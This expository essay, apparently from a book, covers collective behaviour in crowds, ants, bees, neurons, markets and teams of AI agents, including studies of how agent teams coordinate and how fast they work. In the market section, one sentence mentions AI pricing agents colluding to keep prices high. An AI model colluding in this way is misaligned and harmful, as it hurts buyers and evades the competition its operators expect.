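AI agents can also agree too readily without groupthink in Janis's sense. They have no friendships to protect, and stress or low self-esteem can hardly explain their behaviour. A leader's influence is more likely to carry over, because it only requires the others to give one member's messages a lot of weight. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of AI agents making clinical decisions, found that giving the chair a persona made decisions more consistent but also more biased. A hospital that judged such a panel by its consistency would therefore overrate it.

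### Do crowds lose their reason?

The French writer Gustave Le Bon argued in 1895 that people in a crowd lose their sense of self and their ability to reason. According to *Explaining effervescence*, he thought emotions spread through the crowd like an infection, until its members could no longer control their behaviour. Psychologists later developed this into the theory of deindividuation, in which people who are anonymous and immersed in a group become less aware of themselves and so break social rules.

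An experiment with children at Halloween supports part of the theory. According to PsyPost, the first child to approach a table of sweets and money was more likely to steal if anonymous or in a group. Most of the others then copied that child, whether or not the child had stolen, so the group's behaviour depended largely on one member.

*Deindividuation and antinormative behavior* (Postmes and Spears, 1998) combined 60 studies to test the theory. Anonymity and group size had only weak effects on whether people broke general social rules. People in these conditions tended instead to do what seemed appropriate in the situation. In an example from the *Encyclopedia of Social Psychology* (extract on Perlego), anonymous people became more aggressive when dressed in cloaks and hoods but less aggressive when dressed in nurses' uniforms. The costume should not have mattered if anonymity simply removed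 restraint.

This result fits the social identity account, in which people in a crowd shift from a personal identity to a shared one, rather than losing their identity, and then follow the norms of the group they identify with. *Disputing deindividuation* (Reicher, Spears and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the remedy for bad group behaviour is to change the group's norms, not to make people feel more like individuals.

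Field studies of riots give the account some support. Stephen Reicher's study of the 1980 riot in the St Pauls district of Bristol found that the crowd attacked the police and some businesses, such as banks, but mostly left local homes and shops alone. *The evolving normative dimensions of "riot"* develops his idea that a shared identity lets a crowd act together and limits what it will do. In 2011, riots spread across England after police shot Mark Duggan, a man from Tottenham in north London. *Solidarity riots in the diffusion of collective action* reports that some people interviewed in Brixton, on the other side of the city, saw the shooting as part of an injustice they shared as Black people.

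However, interviews after a riot are not neutral evidence about its causes. *'Far right just means anyone who wants to support British values'* reviews studies in which describing the police as racist served to justify the rioters, and describing the rioters as criminals served to justify the police. The crowd's choice of targets is better evidence, because a crowd that had lost all reason is unlikely to have been so selective.

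### A riot that depends on one person

Both theories explain a riot by what its members have in common. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that small differences between members can matter more. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before she joins. Thresholds vary with what people would gain from a riot and how much they fear arrest. Everyone is rational, and people join because joining becomes safer as the riot grows, not because they learn from what others do, as the farmers in a cascade do.

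Imagine 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with 1, one with 2, and so on up to 99.

1. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window.
2. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins.
3. The person with threshold 2 sees two rioters and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window. But everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with only one.

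Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Yet 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds, and the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. What a crowd does is therefore weak evidence about its members. A more willing crowd can even do less. If all 100 people had a threshold of 1, nobody would act, because each would be waiting for one other person to start.

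More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters creeps up to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100.

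Chance has a similar effect. Suppose that crowds of 100 form at random in a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common. About 37 percent of the crowds will have nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. About another 14 percent will have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although all come from the same population. Two cities with identical residents could have very different histories of rioting.

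Friendships can also change the outcome. Suppose 48 of the 100 people are rioting and someone with a threshold of 50 percent is still watching. Of her 20 friends in the crowd, 15 have joined, and friends influence her twice as much as strangers. She reacts as if 63 out of 120 people, or 52.5 percent, were rioting, so she joins.

The model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, allowed them to deviate occasionally, with some joining a little early and others hesitating or dropping out. They simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds. With an average error rate of only 3 percent, every crowd eventually rioted, because someone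 bridged each gap in the thresholds by acting early.

So given enough time, a large crowd's outcome may reflect its members' general willingness after all. But groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before, because their members' thresholds are further apart and fewer people might bridge the gaps by accident.

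## How simple parts make capable wholes: ants, bees, neurons and markets

An ant colony can do things that none of its ants could do alone, but it is hard to say how much more capable the colony is, because groups and their members usually face different problems. No task suits both a brain and one of its neurons, for example. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* therefore recommends looking for puzzles that an individual and a group can both attempt, such as carrying a bulky object home, which both ants and people do.

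### The same maze for ants and people

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had both species move a T-shaped load through two narrow slits, from the first of three chambers to the last. The load gets through only after an indirect series of turns. Pushing the long end of the T into the first slit looks right but leads to a dead end.

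The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long. According to Weizmann Institute of Science's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants tried the maze alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. They mistook the load for food and tried to carry it to their nest. People tried a larger copy of the maze alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. Some of the human groups could talk freely. Others had to avoid speech and gestures, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load, as the ants did.

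Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, gives these approximate results:

| Who carried the load | Measure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One ant | Solved it at all | Very few |
| About 7 ants | Solved it at all | 50% |
| About 80 ants | Solved it at all | 100% |
| One person | Solved it in under 13 attempts | 60% |
| Silent group of people | Solved it in under 13 attempts | 17% |
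| Talking group of people | Solved it in under 13 attempts | 75% |

Ants did far better in groups than alone, while people who could not talk did much worse in groups. People still outperformed ants on average, though the table does not show this because its two halves use different measures. Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025) overstates the result by reporting that groups of ants beat groups of people, since only the best ant groups outperformed the worst human ones.

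Talking helped only a little. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that the talking groups did about as well as their average member and worse than their best one, which is weak synergy at most. They were also slow, because they often discussed a move for tens of seconds before making it.

### Momentum as memory

Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' success with a model in which each ant follows two rules:

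1. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls it towards the nest.
2. After about ten seconds she stops steering and pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. This tendency is stronger in larger groups.

Simulated ants with these rules performed much like the real ones, although neither rule refers to the shape of the load or the maze.

The rules work better with more ants because a large group keeps its direction. Suppose each carrier has a 30 percent chance of wanting to turn back at a given moment, independently of the others, and the load turns when most of them want to. With seven carriers, the load turns about one time in eight. With 80, it turns less than one time in a thousand, for the same reason that large juries rarely err in Condorcet's theorem.

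Ofer Feinerman, the study's senior researcher, explains in Temming's *Ants are better team players than people* that when a small group of ants hits a wall, it sets off in a random new direction. A large group slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. This resembles the well-known method of escaping a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. The load's direction serves as a short-term memory, though no single ant needs to remember it.

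The people all understood the puzzle, which seems to have caused part of their trouble. Feinerman told Nautilus that each person had a different idea of the right sequence of moves, which made agreement difficult. Force meters in the handles showed how silent groups settled on a direction. A few people pulled first, the load moved roughly where most of them were pulling, and everyone else quickly started pulling the same way.

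Silent groups were also more likely than individuals to try the most obvious moves first. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people gave up their own plan for the one they expected others to choose. This would differ from the conformity of Asch's subjects, who had already heard the majority's answer. The explanation is plausible, but the meters recorded only how people pulled, and each person in a large group also had a limited view of the maze, which may have affected their choices.

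### How far one puzzle generalises

The finding that people do worse in groups applies only to the silent condition, as Feinerman himself says in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*. Giancotti adds that the people had no pen and paper, no training and not even a day to think it over, although much of human problem-solving depends on such aids.

The ants' result has since held up in other mazes. *Unlike humans, ants work better in larger groups* (Paul, 2026) describes a follow-up from the same laboratory that used loads and mazes of several shapes and sizes. The researchers kept the weight per ant constant, so larger groups had no advantage in strength. Small and large groups did about equally well in easy mazes, but large groups were much more efficient in hard ones.

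NEWSru.co.il's *Большие группы муравьев справляются со сложными задачами лучше компьютерной модели* (2026) reports that the same study also compared the ants with a simulated object moved through the maze by gravity and random jolts. The simulation did about as well as the ants in easy mazes but worse in hard ones. Adding some ant-like behaviour improved it, but the researchers had to adjust it for each maze, while the ants used the same rules in every maze.

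Other ants carry loads with very different results. Buffin, Sasaki and Pratt (2018), in *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport*, had desert ants in Arizona pull a small sled by threads, with 0.3 grams per ant. A lone ant averaged 7.1 millimetres per second and groups averaged 4.0. Badly aligned ants were not to blame, since groups whose members all faced the same way were no faster. The researchers then simulated groups by drawing members at random from the lone ants:

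| Ants | Observed speed (mm/s) | If the slowest member sets the speed | If members' speeds average out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The groups moved about as fast as their slowest member would have, so in Steiner's terms this was a conjunctive task. More ants slowed the group on an open platform, where speed was the only challenge, but made it easier to keep a direction, which was the challenge in the maze. Max Planck Society's *Ants crack the secret to perfect teamwork* describes weaver ants that each pull harder in larger teams, the opposite of the Ringelmann effect in people. Even among ants, then, more members can help or harm, depending on the species and on what makes the task difficult.

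### Trails that remember

Carriers influence each other through the load, but ants can also influence each other through marks on the ground, long after the ant that made them has left. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" for this kind of coordination. He had watched termites build and seen that what one worker had built prompted the next worker's action, so no termite needed a plan or a message from another.

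Goss and colleagues (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, showed how ants can use trails to find a short route. They linked a nest to food with a bridge that had two branches, one twice as long as the other.

1. The first ants found no trail and chose a branch at random. They left a scented chemical, a pheromone, in both directions.
2. Those on the short branch got back sooner, so that branch received its second layer of scent sooner.
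3. Later ants were more likely to take the branch with more scent, and they added to it.
4. Before long nearly all the ants were using the short branch.

Step 3 is positive feedback, in which a lead produces a larger lead. Deneubourg and colleagues measured its strength in 1990 with two branches of equal length. If S and L are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch, the next ant takes the first with a probability of about

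(20 + S)² / [(20 + S)² + (20 + L)²].

After 10 ants on one branch and none on the other, the next ant follows them 69 percent of the time. After 100 on one and 20 on the other, it follows the majority 90 percent of the time. The squares make the ants follow the majority more strongly than its size alone would justify. A slight early lead therefore usually grows until one branch has almost all the traffic, even when the branches are equally good.

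This looks like an information cascade, and it can go wrong in the same way. When the researchers opened the short branch only after the ants had marked the long one, most ants stayed on the long one. But a trail carries information that the farmers' choices in a cascade do not, because its strength depends partly on how quickly ants complete the trip. Copying therefore tends to favour the shorter route.

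Because trail scent evaporates, a colony can stop following a route that no longer leads to food. Suppose a trail loses a tenth of its scent each minute while 20 ants a minute each add one unit. The scent settles at 200 units, where the loss equals the gain. If the food runs out and the ants stop marking the trail, about a third of the scent remains after ten minutes and 4 percent after half an hour. Slow evaporation preserves good routes through quiet spells, but it also preserves bad ones. Real trails often last too long for a colony to correct a mistake quickly. The computer scientist Marco Dorigo's ant colony optimisation, a method for finding short routes through many points, therefore uses artificial trails that evaporate faster.

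### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

When a honeybee colony outgrows its hive, it divides, and the old queen leaves with about 10,000 workers. This swarm hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home, ideally a roomy hollow in a tree. The biologist Thomas Seeley, whose book *Honeybee Democracy* (2010) describes the process, gave five swarms a choice of five boxes on an island with few natural hollows. One box had the ideal volume and the other four were too small. Four of the five swarms chose the best one.

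A scout that finds a site returns and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and length indicate direction and distance. She repeats the dance more times for a better site. Other scouts follow her directions, inspect the site and may dance for it too. Each scout dances less after every return trip and eventually stops, however good the site is.

The gradual decline magnifies differences in quality. Suppose a scout from an excellent site performs 90 circuits of the dance on her first return, a scout from a mediocre site performs 30, and each performs 15 fewer after every trip. The totals are

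90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 and 30 + 15 = 45.

The better site gets three times as much advertising at first but seven times as much in total. The decline in advertising also means that no scout keeps defending an old favourite, whereas people in a discussion often cling to their first preference.

The swarm can choose a site before all the scouts agree, once a quorum of 20 to 30 scouts is there at the same time. These scouts then return to the swarm and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. A higher quorum would make mistakes rarer but the decision slower.

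Scouts' dances influence where other scouts look, but each scout judges the site for herself. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, showed in a simulation that a swarm needs both the influence and the independent judgment. If scouts ignored the dances, they would rarely gather at one site. If they copied other dancers' enthusiasm without inspecting the site, they could all agree on a poor one.

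### Stop signals and ties

Two equally good sites could leave a swarm stuck, with half its scouts dancing for each. In *Stop signals provide cross inhibition in collective decision-making by honeybee swarms*, Seeley and colleagues (2012) offered swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour of paint. Scouts from one box head-butted dancers for the other while buzzing briefly, which made the dancers more likely to stop.

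It is not obvious why this should break a tie, since both sides can use it equally. Pais and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, provide a model that explains it. Let a and b be the shares of scouts committed to two sites of equal value v, and let u be the share still undecided. The first share changes at the rate

vu + vau − a/v − σab.

The four terms stand for scouts that find the site themselves, scouts that others recruit, scouts that lose interest, and scouts that stop signals silence. The number σ measures how strong the signals are. The second share changes at the same rate with a and b swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives the rate at which a lead changes:

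(vu − 1/v)(a − b).

The stop signals cancel out because they remove equally many scouts from each side. But those scouts return to the undecided group, so u rises. Once u is above 1/v², scouts are recruited faster than they lose interest, and the side that is slightly ahead extends its lead. This happens when σ is greater than 4v³/(v² − 1)², which is 3.6 for sites of value 2 but only 1.1 for sites of value 4. With signals of medium strength, a swarm will therefore choose quickly between two excellent sites but wait when both are mediocre, in case a scout finds something better.

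### Neurons that decide and remember

The bees' process closely resembles a leading model of simple decisions in the brain, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Marshall and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, set out the parallel:

| Part of the process | Swarm | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Support builds up | Dancers recruit scouts | Evidence makes a group of neurons more active |
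| Support fades | Scouts stop dancing | The activity leaks away |
| Rivals weaken each other | Scouts switch directly from one site to the other | Inhibitory connections |
| The decision | A quorum at one site | Activity reaches a threshold |

The stop signals that Seeley and colleagues reported three years later resemble inhibitory connections even more closely than direct switching does. With suitable settings, Marshall and colleagues' model of the swarm and the model of the brain both approach the statistically best procedure, which decides in the shortest average time for a given error rate. This similarity between the models' equations suggests that the same design can work with very different parts, but it does not show that real swarms or brains use the best settings.

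Neurons can also jointly recall a pattern that no single one of them holds. The physicist John Hopfield described how in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). Each neuron in a Hopfield network is either on (+1) or off (−1) and is connected to every other neuron. Storing a pattern means setting the connection between each pair of neurons to +1 if they have the same state in the pattern and to −1 if they have opposite states. To update, a neuron multiplies each other neuron's state by the connection between them, adds up the results, and turns on if the sum is positive or off if it is negative.

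A network can store a picture of four pixels, with the top two black (+1) and the bottom two white (−1), as the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The connection between the top two pixels is +1, the connection between the bottom two is also +1, and all connections between top and bottom are −1. Suppose the network starts from (+1, −1, −1, −1), a damaged picture in which the second pixel is white.

1. The second neuron adds up what it receives: (+1)(+1) from the first, (−1)(−1) from the third and (−1)(−1) from the fourth. The sum is 3, so it turns on.
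2. The picture is now (+1, +1, −1, −1). Each of the other neurons gets a sum with the same sign as its present state, so nothing more changes.

The neurons can update in any order. If the first neuron updates before the second, it receives −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 and stays on despite its damaged neighbour.

Hopfield proved that such a network always settles. Its energy is minus the sum, over all pairs of neurons, of the connection between them times their two states. The damaged picture has an energy of 0 and the stored one has −6. An update never raises the energy, and the network has finitely many states, so it must reach a state it does not leave.

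But that state may be the wrong one. The reversed picture, (−1, −1, +1, +1), also has an energy of −6, and the network will settle there if three of the four pixels start out wrong. Larger networks can also settle in the wrong state when they store too many patterns. With random patterns, recall breaks down once there are more than about 14 patterns for every 100 neurons.

### Markets: capable wholes with selfish parts

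Traders in a market, unlike neurons in a brain, compete for profit, and each knows things that the others don't. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices let traders use this knowledge without anyone collecting it in one place. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin, almost all of them without needing to know why.

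In hidden-profile tasks, by contrast, groups did badly when members shared conclusions instead of facts. A school governor who hears only that a colleague prefers Adams cannot tell whether to change her own mind. A price is also a conclusion without its reasons, but a buyer of tin needs to know only how much to economise, and the price is enough for that. People also back a price with their money, which gives them a reason to bid carefully.

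Vernon Smith tested how well real traders manage this in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). He gave each student buyer a card showing the most she could pay for a unit of an imaginary good, and each student seller a card showing the least he could accept. They traded by double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and anyone may accept. Within a few rounds, prices usually came close to the level at which supply equals demand, even though the groups were small and no student knew what was on the others' cards.

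This could have been due to clever trading or to the auction's rules. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) separated the two by replacing people with programs that called out random prices. It measured efficiency as the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total possible.

| Traders | Average efficiency in five markets |
|---|---|
| Graduate business students | About 98% |
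| Random programs that may not trade at a loss | About 99% |
| Random programs without that restriction | About 78% |

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9. The total gain is largest, at 18 − 7 = 11, when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If random traders may lose money, all six will eventually trade, and the total gain is only 22 − 16 = 6, or 55 percent of the maximum. If they may not lose money, the seller with a cost of 9 can trade only with the buyer who values the good at 10. That buyer can also bid higher than anyone else, so a seller with lower costs will probably have accepted one of those bids first.

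The random programs did not learn, remember or plan, yet their market was as efficient as the students'. Gode and Sunder concluded that the market can partly replace the traders' rationality. Calling the programs "zero intelligence" is a slight exaggeration, though, because refusing every losing trade is a sensible policy, whether the trader or the exchange enforces it.

In *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten criticised the result, showing that random traders' prices come close to the theoretical level only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values the good at 200, nobody may quote more than 200, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition among sensible sellers should push the price down towards 50, but random traders will trade at prices anywhere between 50 and 200. Cliff and Bruten's own programs,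 which adjusted their profit margins after seeing other traders' prices, came much closer to the theoretical price.

The criticism is correct about prices, but most of the finding about efficiency still holds. In the example, every trade produces a gain of 150 whatever the price, so the market is fully efficient once every buyer has bought. The price determines only how buyers and sellers split the gain. But Hayek's argument relies on prices, and a user of tin who sees a random price learns little about how scarce tin is. Traders need at least a little intelligence for prices to reflect scarcity.

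Even intelligent traders can get prices badly wrong when they can resell what they buy. Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, let people trade a share that paid an average dividend of 24 cents in each of 15 periods and was then worthless. Traders could therefore calculate that it was worth 3.60 dollars at the start and lost 24 cents of value each period. In 14 of 22 experiments, the price rose well above this value and then crashed. Experienced traders produced fewer bubbles, but did not eliminate them.

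The double auction was much the same as in the earlier experiments, but a buyer could now profit from an overpriced share by reselling it for even more. The price therefore reflected guesses about other people's guesses. A market can also fail because its traders stop competing, for instance when AI agents that set prices collude to keep them high.

### How simple are the parts?

Random traders are simple, but ants, bees and neurons are less so. A scout bee has to judge a cavity, remember where it is and communicate its quality and location through a dance.

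Ants that carry a load also depend on a few members that know more than the rest. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020) had longhorn crazy ants carry a ring across an arena scattered with up to 300 small cubes. Single ants could walk through gaps that stopped the ring. The ants still got the ring through mazes in which cubes blocked 55 percent of the area, close to the 60 percent at which most mazes have no solution.

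To find out how much of this required information, Gelblum and colleagues simulated a ring that rolled towards the nest with random jolts. It did as well as the ants when the cubes were sparse, but much worse when the cubes formed larger traps. Making the ring react to getting stuck did not close the gap, but a version that could detect a way around obstacles up to 10 centimetres away nearly matched the ants. Real groups get this information from ants that walk around near the load and then take hold of it. One such ant can steer the whole group for up to 10 centimetres.

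Ants can get past some obstacles with less knowledge. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) reports that when a group carrying a load to the nest is blocked, it starts to swing from side to side, which helps it get around the barrier. A model of the carriers' forces reproduced the swinging even though no ant in the model sensed the barrier. So the ants' rules alone may be enough to get past a single obstacle, but a maze full of traps requires ants that have found a way around.

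The carriers also have to be responsive enough for an informed ant to steer them. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives*, a robot pulled on the ants' load as an informed ant would. It had the most effect on medium-sized groups, between the small groups that moved erratically and the large ones that moved together. The persistence that helps a large group in a maze therefore also makes it harder to steer. Reversing the load took about as much force as two or three ants can exert.

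Single neurons are far more complicated than Hopfield's on-off units. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the brain's cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it. No single neuron can recognise a face or plan a journey, so the brain does show that parts can be very limited compared with the whole. But because each neuron is so complicated, the brain is not good evidence that a capable whole can consist of trivial parts.

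### Rules that fit a particular job

Members of these groups don't need to work out what would be good for the group. A worker ant rarely has offspring of her own, so her genes survive mainly through her colony, and natural selection favours habits that help the colony. Much the same is true of bees, and of neurons in one body. Traders care about their own profit, but the exchange allows a trade only when both sides accept it. AI agents trained to work alone have no such history, and whether they have suitable rules depends on who builds the team. The training by He and colleagues that taught groups to disclose their private facts was a modest attempt to select for the group's success.

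Feedback then changes what the members do according to how well it works. Scent builds up faster on a short ant trail, bees dance longer for a good site, and a seller who asks too much sells nothing. Voters who follow a wrong majority usually get no such feedback before the decision is made.

The jobs are also narrow. A swarm can choose a home, but it cannot decide to look for something else. Ants can do somewhat more than the T-shaped puzzle suggests. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* describes groups removing dozens of beads from a corridor so that a large piece of food could pass, but this too served only to get food home.

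A rule that works well in the conditions that shaped it can be fatal outside them. Army ants follow the scent of the ants ahead, which normally keeps a raiding party together. If some of them lose the main trail, the leaders may come across the tail of their own column and follow it. The column then closes into a circle, called an ant mill, and the ants renew the scent with every lap. They may keep walking until they die of exhaustion. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a mill 370 metres around, which took each ant two and a half hours to circle.

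## Dividing the work: speed, cost and the size of the team

Adding more ants slows a sled on open ground but helps get a load through a maze. When people or AI agents divide a job, extra members can do harm in two ways. They may try less hard because others are there, or they may work just as hard but get in each other's way. These problems have different remedies, so psychologists have tried to measure them separately.

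### Lost effort and lost coordination

In experiments in the 1880s, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that people pulling in groups of seven reached 56 percent of their individual ability, and in groups of eight only 49 percent. Both groups therefore pulled as much as 3.92 people working alone (7 × 0.56 = 8 × 0.49), so the eighth person added nothing. Ringelmann mainly blamed poor timing, because people rarely pull at exactly the same moment. But his figures could not rule out that people pulled less hard in groups.

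Ingham and colleagues separated the two explanations in 1974. In real groups of six, people pulled at 78 percent of their individual ability. The researchers then blindfolded one participant, put him at the front of the rope and placed helpers behind him who only pretended to pull. The helpers could not disrupt his timing, but participants who thought two or more others were pulling still reached only about 85 percent of their individual ability. So most of the loss in this experiment came from reduced effort.

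In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins did the same with shouting, and named the loss of effort "social loafing". Six people shouting together produced 36 percent of the sound expected from their individual shouts. People who wore headphones and wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them produced 74 percent. Poor coordination therefore roughly halved what was left after the loss of effort (0.36 / 0.74 ≈ 0.49).

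Loafing is easier to prevent than coordination losses. In a follow-up experiment, it disappeared when people believed that the researchers could measure each person's noise. A 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies found loafing on many kinds of task, but less of it when people cared about the task or expected someone to judge their individual contribution. However, individual assessment did not help Diehl and Stroebe's real groups catch up with nominal ones, because members still had to wait their turn to speak.

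Research on AI teams has concentrated on coordination, which has a longer history in software engineering and computing.

### Why extra people can delay a project

Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim programmers now call Brooks's law. The newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more people to keep informed.

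The last of these costs grows fastest. In a group of n members, each can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of links is

n(n − 1)/2.

If every member of a group communicates with every other, five members have 10 links, ten have 45, and 10,000 have almost 50 million. If everyone communicates only with a coordinator, a group of n members has just n − 1 links, but the coordinator has to handle all of them.

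Suppose that everyone on a project works 40 hours a week and spends one of those hours with each colleague. A team of n people then has n(41 − n) hours left for the work. That is 310 hours for ten people and 420 for twenty, but only 330 for thirty and 40 for forty. Beyond 21 people, each new member takes more time from the others than he contributes. Real teams avoid this by limiting who talks to whom, which is possible only if the work divides into fairly independent parts.

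### Amdahl's law

Some work can't be divided at all. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that this limits how much a computer gains from extra processors, and the same reasoning applies to teams. Let p be the share of a task that members can do in parallel, and s the number of members. The undivided part takes as long as before, and the divided part takes 1/s as long, so the team is faster than one member by a factor of

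S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

If nine hours of a ten-hour task can run in parallel, five agents finish it in 1 + 9/5 = 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent.

| Share that can run in parallel | 5 agents | 100 agents | No limit on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

Amdahl's law leaves out the time members spend coordinating, so in his formula an extra member never slows the work. It also assumes the task stays the same size, whereas people who get more processors or colleagues often take on a larger task.

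### Teams of coding agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (*PNAS*, November 2026) tests these ideas on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had to write a library of mathematical functions, analyse simulated data or draw a picture with code. Every job had 20 parts. In the most parallel version, 18 were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each part needed the one before it, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on each other. All the agents in a team ran the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2).

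When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, teams gained most on the parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. Even on the parallel jobs, teams mostly fell short of the speed the law allows, though the shortfall was not significant for teams running Claude.

The formula is not a strict limit for these jobs, however, because it assumes that no other work can happen during the undivided part. In the mixed version, one agent could work through the chain of ten while a second did the ten independent parts. If all the parts took equally long, two agents would be twice as fast as one, while the formula allows only 1.3 times. So the order of the results supports the theory better than the exact comparison with the limit does.

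In a second experiment, the agents chose their own parts and told each other what they were doing.

| Median | Parts assigned in advance | Agents chose their own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Slowest agent's lag behind the others | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

A typical team that organised itself took about 14 percent longer than a single agent. Its members edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had just written, and started on parts that depended on unfinished work. The number of messages, some of which only encouraged teammates, rose with the size of the team, as did the number of rounds in which agents talked without completing anything.

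Self-organisation had one advantage. With fixed assignments, everyone had to wait for a slow agent, but agents who chose their own parts could take over any that the slow agent had not started. This saved little time compared with the time lost to conflicts.

Adding agents also raised costs because the teams used more tokens. On the serial jobs, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. When agents organised themselves, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

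The comparison probably makes central assignment look better than it would on a real project, because the researchers knew in advance which parts depended on which. A real leader would have to work that out, use tokens doing so and sometimes get it wrong. Other evidence also suggests that agents have trouble sharing work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them divide a job.

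### Two hundred and sixty configurations

Coding speed is only one measure of a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared how many tasks single agents and teams completed. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and an "architecture", meaning a way of organising the agents. There were five architectures:

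- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose outputs the system joins together without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator gives out the work and combines the results;
- a decentralised team, in which all the agents discuss the task with each other;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct contact between the other agents.

The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tools and instructions were the same throughout. The researchers also matched the total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

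The study began as a preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The average scores come from a 2026 revision. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent, not percentage points.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%), centralised | about +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9.2%), decentralised | about −35%, independent |
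| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+5.6%), decentralised | about −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+1.7%), independent | 27.8% (−19.2%), centralised |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2.1%), hybrid | 44.4% (−14.9%), independent |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39.1%), hybrid | 17.0% (−70.0%), independent |

Averaged over all the benchmarks and team types, the change was −0.3 percent, so the average hides almost everything of interest.

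Records of the agents' work help explain the extremes. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team divided the task among three agents: one researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third crafted the wall. Only the crafting was necessary. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read news about a merger while others studied official filings and the effects on operations. A single agent tended to run out of steps before it had covered all of these.

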